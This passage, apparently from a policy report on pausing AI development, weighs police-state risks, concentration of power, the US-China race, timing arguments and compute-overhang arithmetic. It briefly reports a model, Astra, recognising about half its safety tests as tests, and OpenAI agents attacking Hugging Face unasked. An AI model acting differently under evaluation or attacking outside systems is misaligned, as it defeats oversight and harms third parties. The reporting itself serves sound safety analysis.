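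He thought that a very long ban would need something close to a global police state. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Suppose a ban made chips eleven times as expensive to produce, but hardware kept improving at that rate. The price would be back where it started after

log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 halvings, or about 7 to 10 years

so governments would have to control research and ever smaller computers as well. Every country would also have to take part. Barnett's comparison is with tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to close them. He would accept a police state only if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if a global pause worked, and the chance that alignment failures would cause an existential catastrophe at only 1 to 2%.

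Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about world dictatorship, since treaties that fail usually do so because countries don't sign or obey them. Voters who dislike AI would still object once a ban affected their laptops. Belrose's estimate of 30 to 40% does look high, since decades of arms inspections have not brought the world noticeably closer to a single government. But Alexander is less sure that a pause would end on time, noting that California nearly stopped housing construction without a police state. Barnett replies that a housing ban can survive exceptions, but an AI ban fails if even one country, such as Switzerland, lets companies train models.

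Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, finds it strange to worry that a pause would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares this to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people won't forget about it. But Germany gave up nuclear power without forgetting about it, so her argument only partly answers the worry. The recombinant DNA moratorium suggests that a clear purpose helps a pause end. Scientists stopped until they agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975. An AI pause is more likely to end if it has an exit condition (a finding or event that allows governments to lift the restrictions) that researchers could realistically meet.

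### Power for governments and large companies

Quintin Pope, who also took part in the 2023 debate, thought the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power. A ruler today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. AI systems may be more obedient than people, and anyone rich enough can run thousands of them. Governments could have them read every citizen's messages.

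Pope feared that regulation could make this worse. If an official panel had to approve each new use of AI and could refuse on vague grounds, politicians would fight to control it. The panel would also have a reason never to accept that anyone had solved alignment, because doing so would eliminate its job. But he didn't object to every pause. He thought a pause that affected all leading companies equally would probably spread power more widely by letting smaller companies catch up, and he tentatively thought slower hardware progress would help too. A pause that bound only half the leading companies would let the other half pull further ahead.

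By Pope's reasoning, a halt to chip production does fairly well, while some other plans do badly. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a global body that could decide who may train any model with more than a billion parameters, even if individual countries object. GPT-2 already exceeded that threshold in 2019. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and power, notes that PauseAI concedes this body would create "a single point of failure".

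Other critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newcomers. The analyst Gil Luria said in the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown big enough to encourage regulation and control what it looked like. China's Global Times, quoted by Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, made a similar complaint about "regulatory monopolies".

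Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly make its product's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to impose it.

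Trump has the opposite suspicion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The same rules can hardly both ruin the big companies and protect them from competition, and which is more likely depends on how strict the rules are. Licences and compulsory evaluators would burden a start-up trying to reach the frontier, so the charge of capture has some force against Amodei's proposals. It is much less convincing against MIRI's treaty, which would make the companies' main business illegal, although they could still sell the best models anyone was allowed to own.

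Power may become concentrated without a pause too. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that this could be the "default path", because better AI needs ever larger data centres that only a few organisations can afford.

### The race with China

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei published his first essay. In Ireland on 13 September 2026, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but did not say what kind, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the danger "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

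People who take the danger seriously make the same argument more carefully. If the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the others, even a few months might matter. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build superintelligence first. The risk to the United States of slowing down depends on the size of its lead and on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies.

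ChinaTalk's estimate that China is six to seven months behind rests largely on work by the research group Epoch AI, which measures from public release dates. American companies often use their best models privately for months before release, so the article suggests adding about two months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, bases a separate estimate on computing power. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should be worth a 13-month lead, but Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation.

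These figures give a rough idea of what a slowdown would cost. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if each is worth the same amount of time, one doubling is worth

13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3 months

and American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. The AI Futures Project's computing-power minimums would be far more drastic, since they would leave only 5% for improving capabilities:

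16 × 0.05 = 0.8

American companies would then have slightly less computing power for this purpose than Chinese companies would if they devoted all of theirs to it. In practice, Chinese companies also need computing power to serve customers. Still, a severe slowdown might eliminate the American lead, even if that lead could easily survive a mild one.

Slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy. In a scenario from ChinaTalk, American companies keep each new model private for six more months. Chinese companies lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap between the two might hardly change. This assumes that Chinese companies can still copy freely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that others harvest by 90 to 99%. If the defences hold, Chinese companies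 already depend less on copying, so an American slowdown would hold them back less. But the defences may not hold, because resellers offer access to Claude in China and users can still see the actions a model takes when it writes code.

The US has a real lead over China, but not a long one. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. That would be about six months after Anthropic released Mythos more widely.

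Alexander thinks American politicians who fear losing the AI race to China should worry more about chip exports than safety laws. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. He noted that Sacks opposed safety rules for the sake of the race while trying to loosen the controls on chip exports. Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who say that any regulation will lose the race, but it doesn't show that America could pause alone without losing its lead, because those laws mostly required companies to test their models and disclose the results. He answered objections to a pause by saying that most advocates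 want China to stop as well. In 2023, he had suggested that America could start negotiating a pause and sign an agreement only if enough other countries did.

The United States and China may also be competing for different things. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes the United States as ahead in software and in large models that act as agents, and China as ahead in physical AI. Alexander believes China plans to accept somewhat weaker models and win by putting them into factories, robots and drones. A pause on frontier training would leave American companies free to compete in those applications.

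### Whether the danger is overstated

Huang has called AI doomsday scenarios totally unfounded and says companies have made great progress in defending against cyberattacks. His company, Nvidia, sells chips that a pause would make less valuable. Nvidia's shares fell 3% on the Monday after Amodei's essay, and Intel's fell 6%.

Belrose gives a more detailed argument for optimism. Most children grow up reasonably kind even though nobody can see or adjust every connection in their brains, whereas developers can read every number in an AI model, and training adjusts each one to reduce the model's errors. She argues that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the model score well. She also thought that developers could already align GPT-4 quite well, and that a pause would force safety researchers to work with outdated models.

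Other participants replied that a model might behave well for the wrong reasons. Training measures the error in a model's outputs, but a model that wants to help people and one that behaves well only because it expects to gain can give identical outputs. Belrose would answer that training favours the simpler model. Nobody in 2023 could show which side was right.

The behaviour of later models has made her optimism harder to share. Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Both cases are evidence against the view that developers already know how to make their models behave, though neither proves that a more capable model would try to take over. Manheim concluded from the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, so he hoped new evidence would eventually bring the two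 sides together.

### What a delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed recent case that waiting is dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability x that it kills everybody, then increases life expectancy if

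(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. If people have 40 years left on average, each year of delay gives a person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, which outweighs the chance of dying. Once the risk is down to 20%, another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of only 2.5%, so waiting no longer helps. Getting from 50% to 20% would take about nine years in this simplified version, and in Bostrom's own models the best delay is usually less than ten. He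 would often favour moving quickly towards advanced AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom (2003) calculated that a utilitarian who also counts future people should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He isn't recommending the narrower view, and in the online discussion of the newer paper he wrote that it might be one part of a more plausible ethics. One commenter feared that people would quote the paper's calculation as support for acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A pause would also preserve some of the benefits of AI, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and even MIRI's treaty would allow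 specialised AI for drug discovery.

Alexander counts the other dangers that a world without advanced AI would face. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought there was a better than even chance that within a century people would either be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or living in a society in serious decline. If that risk were exactly 50% and spread evenly over the century, a ten-year pause would carry about a 7% risk of its own:

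1 − 0.5^(10/100) ≈ 0.07

To be worth it, the pause would have to reduce the danger from AI by about six percentage points, from 20% to 14%. Alexander expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the first ten years of a pause should add less risk than that. He does not think this means he has to support faster AI development, because short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well without adding too much to the risk of social collapse.

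## Whether the order of restrictions prevents a sudden jump

Alexander's calculation assumes that a ten-year pause gains ten years. If developers could catch up within months of resuming, the world would have faced its other dangers for ten years and gained little time with the models that matter most. The commenter who proposed stopping chips first, then algorithms, then scaling chose that order so that developers would have less catching up to do.

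### What an overhang needs

In *Cruxes for overhang*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests measuring an overhang by how much more computing power leading developers could quickly put into training if they wanted to and were allowed to. If a developer could soon train a model with 100 times the effective computing power of its best existing one, the overhang is 100-fold.

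An overhang causes a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. A restriction might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it.

Second, developers must be able to catch up quickly. Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. In one, hardware and knowledge determine how capable AI could be, and developers reach that level as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old speed, so a four-year pause leaves AI permanently four years behind where it would have been. He expects something in between. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same company had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, staff and data that help build the next ones, and a pause interrupts all of this.

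A country that cheats can exploit an overhang even if the pause never officially ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country six months behind the leader. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. If it obeys for two years and then cheats, it needs only 5.74 months, because computing power has doubled every six months while neither country's models have improved. The exact figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

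### A four-year example

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each year the capacity of the world's AI chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. Over four years, chip capacity grows by a factor of 2^4 = 16 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3^4 = 81. The table shows how much effective computing power developers could gain if every restriction ended on the same day.

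| What governments freeze for four years | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithms | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16 | 81 | 1,296-fold |
| Training and algorithms | 16 | 1 | 16-fold |
| Training and chips | 1 | 81 | 81-fold |
| All three | 1 | 1 | None |

The first and third rows hold only if the limit on training keeps models from improving at all. A fixed limit in FLOP would still let them improve, because developers could use better algorithms in the runs they were allowed. Models would get the 81-fold gain gradually during the pause. When the pause ended, only the 16-fold gain from chips would remain, or nothing if chips were frozen too. A fixed limit therefore leaves a smaller jump than a strict halt, but only because it allows more progress during the pause.

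Suppose governments can introduce only one restriction a year, and all the restrictions end after four years. Suppose also that a developer could already train a model with four times the computing power it used to train its best one, by pooling its chips or taking some away from customers.

| Order | Frontier when training stops, compared with the start | Possible jump after four years |
|---|---|---|
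| Chips at once, algorithms after one year, training after two | 12-fold | None |
| Training at once, algorithms after one year, chips after two | No change | 48-fold |
| All three at once | No change | 4-fold |

When chips come first, algorithms improve threefold before research stops. Developers then have another year to use the spare capacity they started with, which gives

3 × 4 = 12

That uses up the spare capacity, so there is nothing left to release. When training comes first, the spare capacity remains, algorithms improve for one year and chips for two:

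4 × 3 × 2^2 = 48

The chips-first order also holds up better if governments fail to stop research. Algorithms would improve ninefold in the two years between the end of training and the end of the pause, leaving a ninefold jump. With training stopped first, the same failure would leave a jump of

4 × 2^2 × 3^4 = 1,296

### More capable models at the start

Under the chips-first order, the pause starts with models that have 12 times the effective computing power of today's. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at ten times today's level. Developers would then build one before training stopped, so avoiding a later jump would not prevent the danger. If governments froze everything at once, developers would stay below the dangerous level during the pause, and even a fourfold jump afterwards would not reach it. Stopping training first would keep developers below that level for four years and then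 let them jump well past it.

Nobody knows where that point is. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, explains why this matters so much for the overhang argument by distinguishing two phases. In the first, companies are still increasing what they spend on a training run. In the second, they already spend as much as they are willing to, and runs grow mainly because computing gets cheaper. Training larger models now can reduce a later jump if dangerous AI arrives in the second phase. If it arrives in the first, there is plenty of room for a jump anyway, and training larger models now mostly brings the danger closer.

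Gloor also thinks slowing AI too late would do more harm than slowing it too early, because a government that acts too late may not get another chance. If it acts too early, dangerous AI is still far off, and developers who evade the limits can't yet do catastrophic damage. This is a good reason to be wary of restricting training last, especially after the attack on Hugging Face.

### How realistic the rates are

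The assumed growth in chips is low. At MIRI's figure of tenfold every two years, the world's chip stock would grow 100-fold in four. The assumption for algorithms is closer to the usual estimate. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites a 2024 finding that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes 64-fold in four years. Together these rates give

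100 × 64 = 6,400

which is about five times the figure in the example.

Spending could add to the jump. In the online discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post written in August 2023, one commenter estimated the effect of a three-year pause on large training runs by multiplying a 64-fold gain from hardware by 64 for algorithms and 8 for companies' growing willingness to pay, for a total of about 32,000. The hardware figure assumes three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, although the two generations it is based on came out about two years apart. If three generations took six years instead, hardware would improve only eightfold in three years, and the total would be about 4,000.

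A large increase in computing power need not cause an equally large jump in capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, 16 times as many chips would make research four times as fast, so developers would still need time to exploit the overhang.

Companies could also choose not to use the extra computing power available after a pause to speed up capability research. In a model where computing power quadruples every year, a company normally spends half of its computing power on capability research. If it waits a year, it can follow its original schedule with only an eighth, and use the three-eighths this frees up for safety. A company with close competitors would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, so a regulator would have to require it.

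### Looking for overhang in other technologies

If overhang were common, it should have appeared after other technologies were held back. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He looked for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth as developers used inputs that had improved during the pause, but he found no good example.

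The closest example of a sudden jump after a pause was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war drew industry into other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines that had been developed for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record that year, and records rose very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the pre-war trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and with more money someone might have built a jet car earlier.

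Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. But the pause had a technical cause, since engineers had to make three changes at once before the next design would work. Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933. He could not find good data on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

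Heninger suggests that overhang is rare partly because governments seldom lift restrictions suddenly and completely. The groups that won a ban still exist when it is due to end, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence. Investors and skilled workers may also have moved to other fields. He concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than a faster one.

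Heninger's findings are better evidence about how bans end than about what would happen if one ended overnight. Very few of his cases involved a complete ban followed by a complete repeal, so they provide little information about how quickly AI developers could catch up. One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper even if AI development stops. The objection is reasonable, and none of his examples is evidence against it.

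In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The great powers limited their battleships, but aircraft kept improving. After the limits ended in 1936 and war came, the United States built aircraft carriers rapidly. The reader estimated that its carrier strength grew about eightfold by 1945.

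Heninger checked the data on total naval tonnage and found a pattern like overhang for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of ten. A naval history writer added that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the earlier treaties. The case is weak evidence that overhang is common, but it suggests that an international crisis could end an AI agreement and also make governments willing to spend far more on AI.

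### Whether chip production would keep growing

The example assumes that chips keep improving and multiplying while training is paused. *Against argument from overhang risk* disputes this. If companies couldn't train larger models, they would have less use for new chips, data centres and researchers, so investors would put less money into all three. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence, so after a pause developers might need nearly as long to make the same progress as they would have needed without one.

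Commenters replied that companies would still want chips to run existing models. Nvidia also sells to customers who don't train frontier models. One commenter thought that factories and expertise limited chip production more than demand did, so a modest fall in demand would make little difference. Another expected existing commitments to keep hardware research going for a few years.

The answer depends on how much computing power companies use for training and research. In the scenario that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models, a company uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If capability research stopped and customers took over its share, they would need to use

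95 ÷ 45 ≈ 2.1

times as much to keep every chip busy. If customer demand doubled every year, that would take about 13 months. After that, the company would need more chips again.

Demand for inference was a weaker argument in 2023, when far fewer people and businesses used AI. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof writes that AI companies were already short of computing power by 2026, and takes this as a sign that less overhang would build up. The shortage seems more likely to increase the overhang, because chipmakers with customers waiting have a strong reason to keep expanding. Existing models could also spread much further. Tom Reed summarises an interview in which an AI researcher says that people could spend years learning to use today's systems better.

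Demand would probably still grow more slowly than without a pause, since many companies buy chips in the hope of building much better models. Felipecalerof expects this effect to increase over time. Chipmakers get better and cheaper largely by producing in volume, so several years of weaker demand would slow hardware progress, while a six-month pause would hardly affect it. Suppose that a pause halved the pace of both chips and algorithms, so that four years brought only two years' worth of progress. The possible jump would then be

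6^2 = 36

instead of 1,296. That is a big reduction, but a 36-fold jump could still take developers from a safe model to a dangerous one.

An inference-only chip would weaken the link between customer demand and overhang. Under the hardwired pause, factories could increase the world's capacity to run existing models 16-fold without increasing its capacity to train new ones.

Freezing chips may have its own drawback. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that today's methods may be very inefficient because researchers can count on getting more computing power. If they knew they would get no more, they might look for fundamentally better algorithms, some of which would also work well on larger systems. Stein-Perlman doubted that companies were overlooking such methods, though he was not confident. A shortage of chips for experiments would also hold researchers back.

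### Raising the limit gradually

Governments could also deal with the overhang when they lift the restrictions. Stein-Perlman recommends deciding in advance what will follow a limit on training, such as safety tests for each run or a limit that rises gradually. In the example, developers have a 1,296-fold overhang after a four-year halt to training. If chips and algorithms then stopped improving and governments let effective computing power grow sixfold a year, developers would need four years to use it up:

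6^4 = 1,296

If chips and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the overhang would never shrink. AI would advance at its old pace with a four-year delay. This is much better than a sudden jump, but governments would have to enforce a limit indefinitely.

Felipecalerof would let the limit rise from the beginning. Like the advocates of a surgical pause, he thinks time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous. A short pause well before that stage only postpones it, and the rapid catch-up afterwards might take developers through it faster. If effective computing power could double every year during the slowdown, models would gain 16-fold over four years and the overhang would be

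1,296 ÷ 16 = 81-fold

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would tie each increase to evidence of safety. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by a return to the old race. He also suggests that limits on computing power could become stricter as algorithms improve.

A gradual approach needs a limit that people continue to obey, and felipecalerof points out that a growing overhang makes this harder. In the example, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start of the pause would need

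100,000 ÷ 81 ≈ 1,235

chips of the same kind four years later. Many more companies and countries could then afford to break the limit, and they would gain more by doing so. Governments might eventually have to let AI advance faster or restrict chips and research after all. Felipecalerof considers restrictions on chip factories far too damaging to other uses of computing. But if governments want to hold a low limit for many years, leaving the factories alone makes enforcement steadily harder.

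### When the order matters

The order matters most when governments have to introduce restrictions years apart and can't rely on lifting them gradually. If existing models are still far from dangerous, governments can stop the supply of new chips first and let developers use up their spare capacity before training stops. This makes the pause more stable, in that nobody can gain much by cheating and a sudden end does less harm.

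If there is little margin, training has to stop first. Governments would need to restrict chips soon afterwards, because each year of delay would double the possible jump in the example. A year's delay in restricting algorithm research would triple it. On this arithmetic alone, governments should restrict algorithm research before chips. The practical argument for restricting chips first is that a factory closure is much easier to verify than a halt to research.

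The incidents of 2026 make it hard to justify two more years of larger training runs just to avoid a jump later. Stopping frontier training and the production of training-capable chips together would avoid most of the risk of a jump. Under a strict halt, the remaining overhang would come from spare capacity and better algorithms, and governments could allow its use gradually if they kept control of the existing chips.

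## How fast better algorithms wear down a limit on computing power

The four-year example assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. That rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, but several newer estimates are much higher. The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed limit on computing power stops working, though a shortage of chips may also slow that improvement.

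### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers compare how much computing power an old and a new method need to reach the same capability, and they count gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

To get a yearly rate, researchers can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computing power, and see how fast the requirement fell. They can also fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Both approaches suffer from a lack of data, because companies often don't reveal how much computing power they used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho shows how badly this can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 came out. It performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would be

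5^12 ≈ 244 million

a year, which nobody believes.

For the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

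MIRI's draft treaty gives the gain from the transformer as 7.2-fold, a figure usually credited to the same study. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's figure as 60-fold. The paper's own experiments suggest a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs and more at larger scales, so a single number may be the wrong way to describe it.

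### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. That estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, gives central estimates of sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold, depending on the method.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the prominent estimates. Aaron Scher, one of the draft treaty's authors, found how fast the computing requirement fell for each of several capability levels, then averaged the rates, weighting each by his own judgement. The average was a 60-fold improvement a year, which halves the requirement every two months, but the median was 16-fold. Epoch AI lists his overall guess as 20-fold.

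Some estimates still cluster around the old figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three of them agree closely: Epoch's threefold, Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold, and a threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is partly a coincidence, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not of training them. Tenfold seems the most reasonable central figure for training, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

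### How long a fixed limit lasts

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall 100-fold is

t = ln 100 ÷ ln r

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^22 after about 4.2 years. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban on all training at 10^24 FLOP and requires no permission below 10^22, so training a model with that capability would go from banned to unrestricted in that time. At the treaty's assumed speeds, 16 H100s would need two years to train the model today, but only about a week 4.2 years from now. By then, a single H100 could train it in four months.

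| Yearly gain | Source | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 3.5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 best guess | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | Scher's high estimate | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

The last column starts from a run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, the example used earlier for a frontier model. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, anyone allowed to use 10^24 FLOP could match that model in two and a half years. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem if chip factories stay open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the threefold rate for algorithms, that would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year.

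The fastest rates probably exaggerate what a secret project could do during a pause. They describe how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, and distillation, which trains a model to imitate a better one, makes catching up much easier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the computing power. If the pause worked, nobody would have a model beyond the frontier, so a secret project would have to get past it without a teacher. Distillation can't fully explain the fastest rates, though, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

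### How much of the progress depends on chips

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. At a modest level of performance it was about 8-fold, and at a better one 29-fold. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, it was 352-fold. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 at that scale by striking a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. All the other improvements together added 2.6:

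352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

which is about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the transformer and the better balance, both of which pay off more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws out what this means: without growing computing power, the apparent progress in algorithms would have been much smaller. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run, Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

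Developers who can't train larger models lose the part of the gain from better algorithms that depends on scale. They may also fail to discover new methods, because a method that works well only in a large training run can look unimpressive in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restrictions on computing power may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

But they trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and they ran no experiments on data. Ho thinks better data explains a large share of recent progress. In the year before he wrote, models improved although training runs barely grew, and scale can't easily explain that improvement. If a developer can get most of its gains by generating better training data, limiting the size of its training runs will slow it less.

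In a 2026 online discussion of Senator Sanders's plan for a moratorium on new data centres, one commenter guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depended on growing hardware, so freezing hardware would cut AI progress to a quarter of its speed. Someone who works on the AI Futures Project's model tested this with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. The model's date for Automated Coder was 2030 by default, and 2039 with no growth in computing power for training or experiments after the start of 2027. This matches the commenter's guess, since progress that would have taken three years from 2027 took twelve.

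The main assumptions are about how research effort grows:

- Ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research effort 2.5 times as large.
- A hundred times as much coding labour makes it about three times as large, including a small allowance for other research staff.
- Computing power for experiments grows about threefold a year now and twofold by 2030, while human labour grows twofold and then 1.5-fold.

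On these figures, computing power alone makes research effort grow about 1.4-fold a year, and labour alone about 1.15-fold. The share of the growth that depends on chips is then

ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 70%

A freeze therefore eventually slows the improvement of algorithms to 30% of the rate it would have had. The slowdown is gradual because researchers at first have nearly as many chips as they would have had anyway. Averaged over the first twelve years, algorithms improve at about half the speed they would have without a freeze. Training runs also stop growing, which roughly halves progress again.

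The nine-year delay depends on freezing early. When the same person moved the freeze to the start of 2029, Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, a delay of only about a year. The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence still grew from 1.3 years to four, so a late freeze would slow the most dangerous part. The AI Futures Project currently forecasts Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, so a freeze in early 2027 might already be late.

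### How far AI now speeds up AI research

The simplified calculation also leaves out automation. If AI systems do more of the research, research labour can grow much faster than companies can hire people, and a freeze on chips slows progress less. The best evidence so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025.

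Over 11 weeks, METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. On the company's own combined benchmark score, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in the size of training runs did not cause the speedup, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

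METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, a poll in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark score is also limited because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

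An earlier estimate is consistent with this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish a research task without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the increase over time may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that more research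 activity doesn't prove that science is advancing faster.

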